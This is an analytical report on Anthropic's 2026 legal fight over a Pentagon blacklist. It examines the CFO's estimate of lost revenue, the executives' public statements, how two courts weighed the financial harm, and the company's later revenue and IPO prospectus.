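In this example, Anthropic loses $300 million under the narrow reading, which counts only the Pentagon work. That is less than the full $400 million because Hegseth allowed up to six months for the phase-out. Under the broad reading, Anthropic loses $3 billion. The loss is larger because the broad reading also affects the other 98 percent of revenue, where even a small chance of losing a customer puts a lot of money at risk.

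Rao's wording allows for an even wider range. It fits both $200 million and $5 billion, a 25-fold difference, but also $900 million and $2 billion, which differ by just over a factor of two.

The total in this example depends heavily on the chance assumed for ordinary customers. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent would add $600 million, almost as much as the $700 million added if every defense contractor took the strict reading and canceled everything. Anthropic had the least evidence about ordinary customers, with only about ten days of complaints and stalled deals. If the chance were 10 percent for companies with other federal contracts and 1 percent for ordinary customers, the total would fall to about $1.6 billion, which few people would call "multiple billions".

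An expected loss is an average and may not resemble any likely outcome. Customers read the same news and follow the same court case, so many may react the same way. The $3 billion in the example could mean a two-in-three chance of losing $300 million and a one-in-three chance of losing $8.4 billion.

### What Rao disclosed

The public text of Rao's declaration has one of the inputs that this calculation needs, and only for one group of customers.

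| Input | What Rao gave |
|---|---|
| 2026 revenue without the blacklist | Nothing |
| Revenue from each customer group | Nothing |
| Chance of a maximal reading | No number, only that customers dependent on the Pentagon were the most likely to take it |
| Share withdrawn by those customers | 50 to 100 percent |
| Share withdrawn by other customers | Nothing |
| How long the measures would last | Nothing |

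A reader can follow Rao's reasoning but can't check his result. Anthropic had good reason to keep revenue by customer group private, because competitors could use it to see which industries paid the most. But companies can ask a court to accept such figures under seal, so keeping them private didn't require withholding them from the judge.

Rao didn't say how long he assumed the measures would last, which matters as much as the missing revenue figure. The estimated loss for 2026 should be much higher if the measures last until December than if a court blocks them in April. Rao presumably assumed they would last, since he was asking the court to stop them.

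It is also unclear whether Rao's team subtracted revenue from new customers. If demand was strong enough, Anthropic could sell a departing bank's computing capacity to someone else and might lose little revenue. But Rao described the loop of fleeing customers and investors separately, as harm "well beyond the immediate consequences" of the measures. His team probably left it out of the revenue estimate, which would make that estimate too low if the loop occurred.

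### Anthropic's size in March 2026

Financial details that emerged before Anthropic went public support Rao's statement that the company had earned more than $5 billion and spent more than $10 billion on its models. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cited a Reuters report on a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. That was 12 times the 2024 figure, which implies revenue of about $380 million in 2024. The two years add up to almost exactly $5 billion, and 2023 revenue takes the total above that.

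Rao's "to date" therefore seems to have meant the end of 2025, as a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.731 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the final prospectus. Anthropic probably earned $1.5 billion to $3 billion of this in January and February, so the true total when it sued on March 9 was closer to $7 billion. "More than $5 billion" was still accurate, and the company may not have finished its February accounts, but the figure understated Anthropic's size.

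The draft prospectus also showed that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Spending over the two years totaled about $9.8 billion, which fits Rao's $10 billion once earlier spending is added. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 but ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it raised another $30 billion in February. It could have survived losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it would have had less to spend on its next models.

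The third common measure of Anthropic's size in March was run-rate revenue of almost $20 billion, more than double the rate of late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. A Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) said that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. If usage brought in $1.2 billion in 28 days and subscriptions $300 million in a month, the run rate would be $19.2 billion. Because this method gives a lot of weight to the latest month, one unusually busy month for a few large customers would raise the figure for the whole year.

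The run rate still allows a rough test of Rao's estimate. If sales had stayed at $19 billion a year from March 9, Anthropic would have taken in about $15.5 billion by the end of December. A loss of $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" can mean, would be 13 percent of that. If customers who took the maximal reading cut their spending by half, they would have to account for about 26 percent of Anthropic's revenue to cause that loss, a far larger share than Smith's evidence of worried customers establishes.

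But Anthropic was growing fast, and Rao's team surely expected more than $15.5 billion. If it had expected twice as much, customers providing only 13 percent of revenue would have had to take the maximal reading, which is easier to believe. The company's actual revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

Anthropic could also have lost this much without a general panic if a few very large customers had left. Dina, again citing Reuters, reported that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and that many of its largest customers had no long-term contracts and could stop spending. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the share was similar in March and was split evenly among the three marketplaces,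 each would have accounted for about $2.6 billion of the $15.5 billion. If one of them had dropped Claude, Anthropic could have lost billions, unless that marketplace's customers kept buying Claude elsewhere.

This makes Rao's estimate more plausible but also more dependent on a handful of decisions, at least one of which was already going in Anthropic's favor. On March 5, four days before the lawsuit, Microsoft said it could continue to work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. If Rao's team had previously assumed a serious chance of losing Microsoft, it should have lowered its estimate, but his declaration doesn't show whether it did.

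### The mistaken $5 billion forecast

Several news reports said that Anthropic expected to lose $5 billion. TechRound, citing Business Insider, wrote that, according to Rao, the company "could lose up to $5 billion in sales" if the government discouraged companies more broadly from working with it. AllMind's *Workers at OpenAI show support for Anthropic* gave the same figure.

In the published text of his declaration, Rao described the possible loss as "multiple billions" and gave no upper limit. He used the $5 billion figure only for Anthropic's past revenue. At a hearing the next day, March 10, Anthropic told the judge only that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year, Deccan Chronicle reported.

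TechRound and AllMind both noted that the supposed loss roughly equaled all of Anthropic's revenue since 2023, which suggests how the mistake happened. A forecast for the rest of 2026 would be very unlikely to match the company's total past sales by chance. More likely, someone combined Rao's vague estimate of the loss with the only precise-looking number in his declaration that was about the right size.

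The error then spread. Ground News' *AI Researchers Rally in Support for Anthropic* attributed the $5 billion to more than 30 AI professionals from OpenAI and Google who had backed Anthropic's case. It also carried a Business Insider summary saying that Anthropic "faces a $5 billion loss", which confuses lost revenue with a financial loss. A company that loses $5 billion of sales also avoids the cost of serving those customers, a large expense for an AI company, so its profits fall by less than that.

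By Rao's account, Anthropic could lose $5 billion. That is almost a third of what it would have earned by December if sales had stayed at their February level. But he did not predict a loss of that size, and the figure should not be used to judge whether his estimate was right.

### Amodei's reassurances

Before Rao warned the court about billions of dollars in possible losses, Anthropic and Dario Amodei publicly described the effect on the business as small. On February 27, Anthropic told commercial customers in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that their access to Claude was "completely unaffected". That evening, Amodei told CBS News that the impact of the designation was "fairly small" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). On March 5, he wrote that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. At about the same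 time, he told The Economist that the designation would touch "a small fraction of our business" (*An interview with Dario Amodei*, 2026).

Amodei's statements are consistent with Rao's lowest estimate if they described only the designation's legal reach. That estimate, hundreds of millions of dollars, is roughly 1 to 6 percent of the $15.5 billion that Anthropic would have earned at its February rate. The two executives disagree only if Amodei was also accounting for customers' fears.

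Amodei had treated those fears as a separate problem before Anthropic sued, so the company didn't invent the distinction for Rao's declaration. He told CBS that Hegseth's post was "designed to create uncertainty" and make people believe the impact would be much larger. He told the Economist that the designation had a limited legal effect on revenue but that he worried about "some kind of wider chilling effect". But Anthropic had already promised on February 27 to go to court, so he may have had the lawsuit in mind.

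Amodei's March 5 message was about the number of customers, while Rao estimated dollars. If two customers can provide nearly a quarter of revenue, Anthropic could lose billions while almost all of its 300,000 business customers carried on as before. Amodei also wrote only about the Section 3252 designation, whereas Rao included the president's order and Hegseth's post.

Customers had reason not to rely on Amodei's reassurance. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts agreed with him that the supply chain statute didn't support Hegseth's ban, but Hegseth had announced it anyway. The Yahoo article that Rao called mistaken described the ban much as Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did in August, when she wrote that it covered all business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military". A contractor that read the ban that broadly in March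 had understood Hegseth correctly, though it might have been wrong about the law.

A sceptic would say that each executive emphasized what his audience needed to hear. Both could be right, because the blacklist's legal reach is separate from how customers react to it. But that distinction could also be used to defend an inflated estimate, because outsiders cannot see how likely Rao's team thought the broadest reading of the blacklist was.

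The sceptic's best evidence is that Amodei and Rao described the company's future differently. In the Economist interview, Amodei mentioned the chilling effect but still said, "I'm not worried about the overall company's trajectory." A few days later, Rao warned of harm that would be "almost impossible to reverse". His warning assumed the measures would remain in force, and Amodei may have expected a court to block them. Even so, if Amodei took the danger as seriously as Rao's declaration suggests, he would probably have sounded more worried in private than he did in public.

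Amodei's reassurances may also have reduced the loss that Rao was predicting. Customers who believed them were less likely to take the maximal reading, and the letter Anthropic received on March 4 gave customers more reason to believe them than they had on February 27. Rao's estimate was therefore much more reliable as a warning of how much Anthropic could lose if fear spread than as a forecast of how many customers would still be afraid after reading the letter.

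## How the courts weighed the financial harm

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned that the company might lose billions of dollars. Anthropic asked two courts to stop the government before most of the losses occurred, rather than to award it that money, so the judges did not have to decide how much the blacklist had cost. They had to decide whether Anthropic faced a kind of harm that justified intervening, and whether that harm outweighed the government's reasons for acting. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the measures before her would "cripple" the company. Thirteen days later, the D.C. Circuit called the financial risk in its own case "relatively contained" and refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion.

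### Why lost revenue usually isn't enough

To get a preliminary injunction, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win its case, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favored it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Courts treat the last two questions as one when the defendant is the government. The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court case that the Navy won because the justices thought its need to train sailors with sonar outweighed the possible harm to whales and other marine mammals.

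Courts require irreparable harm for a preliminary injunction because it restrains a defendant before anyone has proved the case. If money can compensate for the harm later, the judge can wait. For example, if a rival AI company had illegally caused the financial technology company to cut its contract with Anthropic from $10 million to $5 million, Anthropic could have sued the rival for the missing $5 million. It would not have needed an emergency order unless the losses threatened to put it out of business before the trial.

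The federal government is different because nobody can sue it for money unless Congress has consented. The Administrative Procedure Act, on which Anthropic based several of its claims, lets a judge strike down an unlawful agency decision but not award damages for it. Another law makes the government liable for many ordinary wrongs by its employees, but not for libel, slander or interference with contracts, the wrongs closest to Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic could never recover the missing $5 million, so the loss counts as irreparable even though it is easy to measure.

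Both courts accepted this reasoning, which helped Anthropic because its evidence was weakest on the size of the loss. A loss of $300 million is as unrecoverable as one of $3 billion, so Anthropic could meet this part of the test without proving which was more likely. The amount mattered only when a court weighed the loss against the government's interests.

### The Court of Federal Claims

The government suggested that Anthropic could recover its losses by suing for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. The Tucker Act allows such suits. If Anthropic could recover its lost revenue there, the loss would not be irreparable.

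After the March 24 hearing, the government went further and argued that any challenge to an agency's decision to end its contractual relationship with Anthropic belonged in that court. This argument was a greater threat to Anthropic's case because it would have left Lin with no power to rule on those decisions, however much harm they did.

Lin answered both points in footnotes to her March opinion. She wrote that Anthropic wanted her to block the policies that shut it out of government contracting, not to enforce a contract or revive a canceled one. The Court of Federal Claims could not hear such a case and would not award money for it. She cited an earlier ruling that free speech and due process claims fail there because those parts of the Constitution do not themselves require the government to pay anyone. She also cited a 2025 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who thought ordinary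 trial courts could probably hear challenges to policy guidance about contracts.

The breach of contract suit the government suggested could have covered only the government's own contracts with Anthropic, a practical weakness that Lin had no need to discuss. Even the full $200 million from its Pentagon agreement would have been only a tenth of a $2 billion loss. Anthropic would probably have recovered much less, because the government can usually end federal contracts for its own convenience and pay only for the work already done. The banks and drug companies that hesitated had contracts with Anthropic, not with the government, so there was no government promise to enforce.

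### What Lin found in March

In her March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin discussed constitutional harm first and revenue last. She relied on the established rule that losing a constitutional right is itself an irreparable injury. Anthropic was still subject to measures that were probably a punishment for its speech. The government did not dispute that such measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking out, and Lin held that Anthropic did not have to prove it had stopped speaking out.

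Lin treated the lack of a hearing the same way. The president's order barred Anthropic from all federal work, but the company received no meaningful account of the facts behind it and had no chance to object before or after it was issued. She found that Anthropic would probably lose the opportunity to pursue its chosen line of business as a result. Appeals judges had recognized that kind of loss as irreparable in a case about young immigrants whom Arizona had denied driver's licenses.

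Lin next considered the damage to Anthropic's reputation. She cited a 2013 ruling about who could use the name of the Platters, a singing group, for the rule that a loss of goodwill can be irreparable. The appeals court in that case still overturned the injunction, because the trial judge had assumed the harm without evidence. That may be why Lin then turned immediately to the evidence from Anthropic's customers, which she called "concrete, non-speculative".

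She applied that phrase to the harm to Anthropic's "liberty interests", roughly its good name and its freedom to do business. She used the troubled deals to show how customers now saw the company, so it mattered less whether the $180 million in negotiations had collapsed or only stalled. In either case, a bank's hesitation to sign because of the government's label is evidence of damaged goodwill.

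The word "concrete" fits the canceled contracts better than Rao's estimate, which was a forecast. Lin reported only the estimate's range and that it depended on how customers interpreted the measures. She added that the economic harm was probably irreparable too, because Anthropic could not get compensation.

Lin considered the danger from Hegseth's ban on commercial activity immediate, as an injunction requires, even though the government's lawyer had disowned the ban at the March hearing. The lawyer's statement was a good argument against an injunction, but Hegseth had not withdrawn his post, and the government would not agree to an order against the ban. Lin compared this with a 2016 antitrust case in which seafood companies had made a limited promise not to do what the plaintiffs feared. The appeals court thought the danger immediate despite that promise, and the government had offered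 Lin even less.

This finding was important to Anthropic's claim of financial harm because Hegseth's post was the measure most likely to drive away customers with no military work. If Lin had treated the post as harmless, Rao's highest figure would have lost much of its basis.

| Harm Lin found in March | Why it was irreparable | Did it depend on revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment for speech | A continuing breach of a constitutional right is enough | No |
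| Exclusion from federal work without a hearing | Anthropic lost the chance to pursue its line of business | No |
| Damage to reputation and goodwill | Money cannot easily restore customers' trust | Partly, because lost deals were the main evidence |
| Lost sales, including Rao's forecast | The government would not have to repay them | Yes |

Lin could still have granted the injunction without the last row, so the gaps in Rao's estimate were unlikely to hurt Anthropic's case in San Francisco. Her ruling is also only weak support for his figures, because she did not need to test them.

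Lin again relied mainly on her constitutional findings in the final step. She held that a probable violation of constitutional rights weighs heavily in favor of an injunction, because everyone has an interest in a government that obeys the Constitution. The government named one specific danger, that a "hostile and untrustworthy corporate owner" might sabotage a model inside national security systems. Lin replied that her order could not create that danger because it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

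Lin's word "cripple" is harder to justify from the revenue evidence. A company that had just raised $30 billion would have found a $2 billion loss painful but survivable. Rao's warning that some customers and investors might leave and cause others to follow comes closer to supporting the word. Lin did not mention that warning when she discussed irreparable harm, and cited only the revenue range from his declaration.

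### Why the appeals court refused a stay in April

On March 11 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while the court decided whether it was lawful. The test for such a stay is similar to the one Lin applied, but the company must make a "strong showing" that it is likely to win. The judges refused on April 8. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reprints nearly all of their explanation.

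The three judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm". But they thought its interests were "primarily financial in nature", even where the company described them in constitutional terms. They reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have been valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts. They also found that the company had not shown it was speaking less freely during the lawsuit, so the remaining harm from the alleged retaliation was lost income.

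On speech, the two courts disagreed about whether it mattered that Anthropic kept criticizing the government after the blacklist. Lin found this irrelevant, because a company that keeps speaking has still been punished for its speech. The judges in Washington took it to mean that the punishment was hurting Anthropic only financially. Their view of the hearing is less convincing, because a company accused of endangering national security has a reason to want to answer the charge even if no contract depends on it.

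The judges treated the injury as financial and found the amount "not fully clear". They cited Amodei's assurance on March 5 that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He was referring to the number of customers, not the dollars at stake, but the statement hurt Anthropic in court because its own chief executive had made it four days before the company sued.

The judges also saw signs that Anthropic had gained from the dispute. Amodei had told employees that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store. The judges also quoted the trade publication Digiday, which suggested that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might be the best marketing money Silicon Valley had spent in years. That remark is poor evidence of revenue, but the judges were right that a fair measure of the harm would subtract new sales from lost ones. Rao did not say in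 his declaration whether his team had done so.

The judges wrote that Anthropic had benefited from refusing the Pentagon's terms, but they did not discuss the fact that the harm in question came from the exclusion that followed. If the Pentagon had simply moved to another supplier, Anthropic might have won much of the same public sympathy without being blacklisted. But it would probably have attracted less attention, so some of the new business may have resulted from the blacklist.

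Despite these doubts, the judges concluded that Anthropic had documented "potentially significant financial losses", particularly if other agencies followed the Pentagon's lead. They agreed that the losses were irreparable because the company could not recover them. Anthropic therefore passed this part of the test in both courts, but it lost in Washington on the next part.

The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war. They wrote that a stay would make the armed forces prolong their dealings with an "unwanted vendor" of critical AI services during a major conflict. Anthropic had ruled out uses that the Pentagon considered essential. It supplied regular updates to Claude, which contains safeguards against uses the company thinks harmful, and the two sides had recently disagreed about what the existing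 contract allowed in military operations. Judges also defer to the Pentagon on national security.

As a further sign that the relationship had broken down, the judges noted that Amodei had "publicly" called the Pentagon's statements "just straight up lies". In August, Lin had instead traced the phrase to an internal memo to employees, which The Information, a technology news site, had published. The leaked memo shows how angry Amodei was, but he was writing to his staff, not publicly attacking a customer.

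The bigger question is whether a stay would have forced Claude on the military. The Pentagon had already chosen to keep dealing with the unwanted vendor during a six-month phase-out. But a stay would have interfered with the Pentagon's own timetable and let contractors keep building Claude into military products. Lin's injunction did not affect the exclusion, so she could more easily say that her order imposed nothing on the armed forces.

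The two courts also weighed different measures. The judges in Washington were considering only the exclusion from Pentagon work, and by April 8 Lin's injunction had been blocking the other measures for six days. The judges did not mention the injunction in their explanation, but with those measures on hold, the loss they were weighing was probably closer to Rao's lowest estimate than to his highest. "Cripple" and "relatively contained" are therefore less contradictory than they sound.

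The order in which the courts addressed the questions also mattered. Lin first decided that the government had probably broken the law, then counted that against the government when she weighed the harms. The D.C. Circuit called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later, so Anthropic had only its lost revenue to set against the military's needs, and even a much larger loss might not have been enough.

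The judges thought the likely harm was serious enough to expedite the case, and set the argument for May 19. They ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, so the exclusion stayed in force for more than five months after they had accepted that it was probably causing Anthropic losses it could not recover. They did not need to weigh those losses again in the ruling, because a company that loses its case gets no relief, whatever the size of its losses.

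### Stigma-plus and the comparison with Hesai

Anthropic asked Lin for summary judgment on June 10, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, this time seeking permanent relief. Its financial harm came up in two parts of her August decision. The first concerned Anthropic's claim that the government should have given it a hearing before acting.

The Constitution requires a fair procedure only when the government takes away life, liberty or property. Damage to reputation alone does not count as a loss of liberty, because otherwise any insult from an official could lead to a lawsuit. A doctrine called stigma-plus therefore requires a company to show that it lost some legal right or benefit as well as suffering damage to its reputation. The Supreme Court's classic example, from 1971, is a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and barred others from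 selling them alcohol. The law both shamed these people publicly and took away their right to buy alcohol as other adults could.

Lin had a much newer example in Hesai, a Chinese maker of the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to measure distance. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies". On August 18, nine days before Lin's decision, the D.C. Circuit held that the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically made it ineligible for certain government contracts and forms of financial assistance, and that these harms together gave it a right to fair procedure.

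In its August judgment, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's position was similar. The designation had officially labeled the company an "adversary", and the president had accused it of putting American lives at risk. Before February 27, Anthropic could compete for federal work and do business with defense contractors like anyone else, and the measures took that right away. Lin did not have to decide whether Anthropic had a right to keep any existing contract, because losing the chance to compete was enough.

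This made the size of the financial loss matter much less. A company that can no longer bid for federal work has lost a right, whether the work was worth $1 million or $1 billion. When the government objected that some agencies had not yet obeyed the president, Lin replied that the court should look at what the orders told them to do. She mentioned Anthropic's estimate of billions in lost revenue here only to show how much the orders might have cost.

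A company can also prove a loss of liberty by showing that a label is damaging enough to broadly shut it out of its trade. Lin did not rule on that possibility. Anthropic would have found it much harder to prove, since most of its customers had kept buying Claude.

The comparison with Hesai partly worked against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit had found only procedural mistakes in Hesai's case, so it sent the decision back to the Pentagon without striking it down. The government wanted the same outcome for Anthropic. That would have left the label in place while officials fixed the procedural mistakes, so little would have changed for customers nervous about it. Lin refused because she had found that the Section 3252 designation was wrong in substance as well as in procedure.

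Anthropic may have tried to use the Hesai ruling in Washington too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket includes a letter from Anthropic's lawyers on August 19, the day after the ruling, drawing the judges' attention to a new decision. If that decision was Hesai, citing it did not persuade the majority, which rejected the due process claim in September.

### The unrebutted estimate

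Lin also considered the financial harm when she decided whether to make her injunction permanent. By then Anthropic had won most of its claims, so she no longer had to predict who would win. The company still had to show that it had suffered an irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favored an injunction.

She again put the constitutional violations first, then turned to Rao's estimate, which Anthropic had resubmitted with its June motion. According to what she called the "unrebutted" record, the return of the measures would reduce revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon by 50 to 100 percent, and Anthropic's total 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars.

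"Unrebutted" means that the government offered no evidence against the estimate. On summary judgment, a party disputing a fact generally has to produce evidence, such as a sworn statement, a document or an expert's analysis, and not just a lawyer's doubts. The government could have asked to question Rao under oath, or hired an accountant to estimate how many contractors would leave. When the other side doesn't answer sworn testimony supporting a figure, the judge may treat the figure as undisputed.

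Rao's estimate, which nobody contradicted, was good enough to support an injunction, but Lin did not check Anthropic's revenue by customer group or calculate how likely each group was to leave. Rao had not disclosed the numbers she would have needed to do so. Her decision therefore does not show that a loss of $3 billion was more likely than one of $500 million.

Lin also stated the estimate more firmly than Rao had. He wrote in March that the measures "could" cost billions, and his range of 50 to 100 percent applied to customers who took the maximal reading. Lin wrote that revenue "would" decline by these amounts, though she was considering what would happen if every measure returned, including Hegseth's ban. Elsewhere in the judgment, she described the feared result as Anthropic being unable to do any business with defense contractors. That would mean losing all its revenue from them, so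 a range that starts at 50 percent must allow for some contractors ignoring the ban or following it only in part.

The forecast for the whole company was also five months old. Only four months of 2026 remained in which to lose billions, but Anthropic had grown a great deal. It had taken in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and at that pace it would take in about $15.4 billion over four months. A $2 billion loss would be 13 percent of that, the same share as at Anthropic's sales rate in March. The forecast was therefore no less plausible in August than when Rao made it, but largely by luck, since nothing in Lin's judgment indicates that anyone had updated it.

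The government's lawyers probably had little to gain by disputing the size of the loss. If they had persuaded Lin that the true loss would be $200 million, Anthropic would still have had no way to recover it, and the constitutional injuries would have remained. They argued instead that there was no lasting harm, because Anthropic was still speaking freely, agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts, and its revenue and valuation had risen. They also suggested that the government had stopped the conduct Anthropic complained about.

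Lin answered that these facts reflected the protection her injunction had given Anthropic. A defendant who stops doing something after a lawsuit begins must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not resume, and the government was still defending the measures and refusing to agree to an order against them. Striking down Hegseth's decisions alone would not have been enough, because agencies could have resumed carrying out the president's order and Anthropic could have lost its civilian customers again.

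## What happened to Anthropic's business afterwards

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled during 2026, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, so customers clearly did not abandon the company after the blacklist. But Anthropic might have grown faster without the blacklist, and from April 2 Judge Lin's injunction blocked most of the measures that Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, had warned about.

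### Revenue and valuation after February

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion by the end of February, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. In its May funding announcement, Anthropic said the figure had passed $47 billion earlier that month (*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026). Weiss Ratings wrote that it was more than $65 billion by July.

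| Date in 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Valuation | Measures in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $14 billion | $380 billion | None |
| End of February | $19 billion | No new figure | President's order and Hegseth's post |
| May | Over $47 billion | About $965 billion | Section 4713 exclusion |
| July | Over $65 billion | No new figure | Section 4713 exclusion |

Revenue under standard accounting rules also grew quickly. It was $16.286 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Subtracting the first quarter leaves almost $11.6 billion for the second. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This brings Anthropic's revenue for the nine months to about $33 billion, seven times its revenue for all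 of 2025.

Revenue growth slowed sharply over the summer. Second-quarter revenue was almost two and a half times the first quarter's, but third-quarter revenue, at $16.8 billion, was only 45 percent higher than the second's. That is equivalent to about $67 billion a year, barely above the July run rate, so sales probably grew little after July.

Anthropic may not keep all the revenue it reports. Weiss Ratings cited an investor analysis indicating that the company counted some sales through cloud partners in full, while its peers counted only their own share. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 under the first method and $80 under the second. The choice has little effect on the growth rate if the company uses the same method all year. But if that customer left because of the blacklist, reported revenue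 would fall by $100 under the first method, while Anthropic would lose only $80.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. The prospectus is a useful check on what Anthropic said in March, when it was trying to persuade a judge that the government was doing it serious harm. In the prospectus, the company wanted to attract investors, but they could sue if it misled them about its risks.

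Anthropic's prospectus reported an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) attributes about $72.4 billion of it to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company owes the noteholders something worth more and records the increase as a loss. Most of the net loss therefore reflected Anthropic's rising valuation, and almost none of it came from losing customers. The operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.14 billion a year earlier. These half-year figures follow accounting rules, though auditors normally examine interim accounts less closely than a full year's.

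Government agency contracts provided less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The dollar amount depends on which year Anthropic meant. One percent of its 2025 revenue was about $46 million, while 1 percent of its revenue in the twelve months to June 2026 was almost $200 million. The figure doesn't show how much government business Anthropic had lost, because the share could be under 1 percent whether the blacklist had cut that business in half or it had always been small. The figure probably also leaves out Claude's use in products that contractors sell to agencies.

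*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard, quotes a version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in early October. Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result of the president's order and the Pentagon's designation. A loss is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company that writes "may" about a material loss it has already suffered risks misleading investors, so the wording suggests that Anthropic did not think it had yet lost that much. But a company earning $16.8 billion a quarter could lose $100 million without having to call the loss material.

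Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in the public version of its S-1 that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. It said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, had told Lin in March that customers were doing much the same. By October the appeals court in Washington had ruled for the Pentagon, and Anthropic was telling investors that even a win on rehearing might not end the damage to its reputation.

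The warning is weak evidence that customers were still hesitating in October. Lawyers who draft a prospectus try to list anything that might go wrong, and Deccan Chronicle noted that companies routinely warn about changes in government policy. SpaceX had included a similar warning about its relations with federal agencies.

### The government's growth argument

The government cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a reason to refuse a permanent injunction. Lin replied in her August judgment for the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the rise reflected "the restoration of the status quo" under her March injunction. This is a good answer to the question she had to decide, which was what would happen if the measures returned. A contractor that kept buying Claude in June, when the Pentagon could not enforce Hegseth's ban, might still have left if enforcement had resumed.

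Her reply does not cover the 34 days before the injunction took effect, and Anthropic's sales appear to have grown quickly then too. Suppose the yearly rate of sales rose steadily from $9 billion at the end of December to $14 billion on February 12 and $19 billion at the end of that month. Anthropic's revenue for January and February would then have been about $2.1 billion. That leaves about $2.6 billion of the first quarter's revenue for March, a yearly rate of $31 billion. The real March figure was probably a little lower, because these yearly rates are based on the previous few weeks of sales and lag behind when sales are rising.

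Even $2.4 billion would have been far above February's pace, and Lin's injunction cannot explain that growth. The growth is the best evidence that the blacklist did not cause a general panic among customers, but it is much weaker evidence about slower reactions. A bank may need weeks to choose another model, and a contractor that has built Claude into a product keeps paying for it until the replacement works. Some customers may also have stayed because they expected a court to intervene, since Anthropic had promised on February 27 to sue.

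### The missing comparison

To measure the harm, Anthropic would have to compare its actual revenue with what it would have earned without the blacklist. Suppose a company earns $5 billion one year and $15 billion the next, but would have earned $16 billion if the government had not discouraged some of its customers. It has lost $1 billion in revenue even though its sales tripled. That loss doesn't appear in its accounts, because the $16 billion has to be estimated.

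A short delay in growth could have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue without anyone noticing. The company earned about $0.8 billion every two weeks at its early March pace and about $2.6 billion at its third-quarter pace. If the blacklist had set back all of its growth by two weeks, Anthropic would have had two more weeks at the earlier pace and two fewer at the later one. It would have lost about $1.8 billion by the end of September, close to Rao's "multiple billions". This calculation does not show that such a delay happened, but Anthropic's rapid revenue growth does not rule it out.

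A rising valuation can also hide harm. If fear of the government led investors to value Anthropic 2 percent lower in May, the company would otherwise have been worth about $985 billion instead of $965 billion. Shareholders would have lost about $20 billion even though the company's value had more than doubled. Valuation is an even poorer guide than revenue to harm in 2026, because investors are paying for the profits they expect over many years.

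Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing the customers that had the most to fear from the blacklist with similar customers that had little to fear. Suppose defense contractors spent $200 million on Claude in the six months before the blacklist and $400 million in the six months after it, while engineering firms with no military work increased their spending by 150 percent. At that growth rate, the contractors would have spent $500 million, so the estimated loss is $100 million even though their spending doubled.

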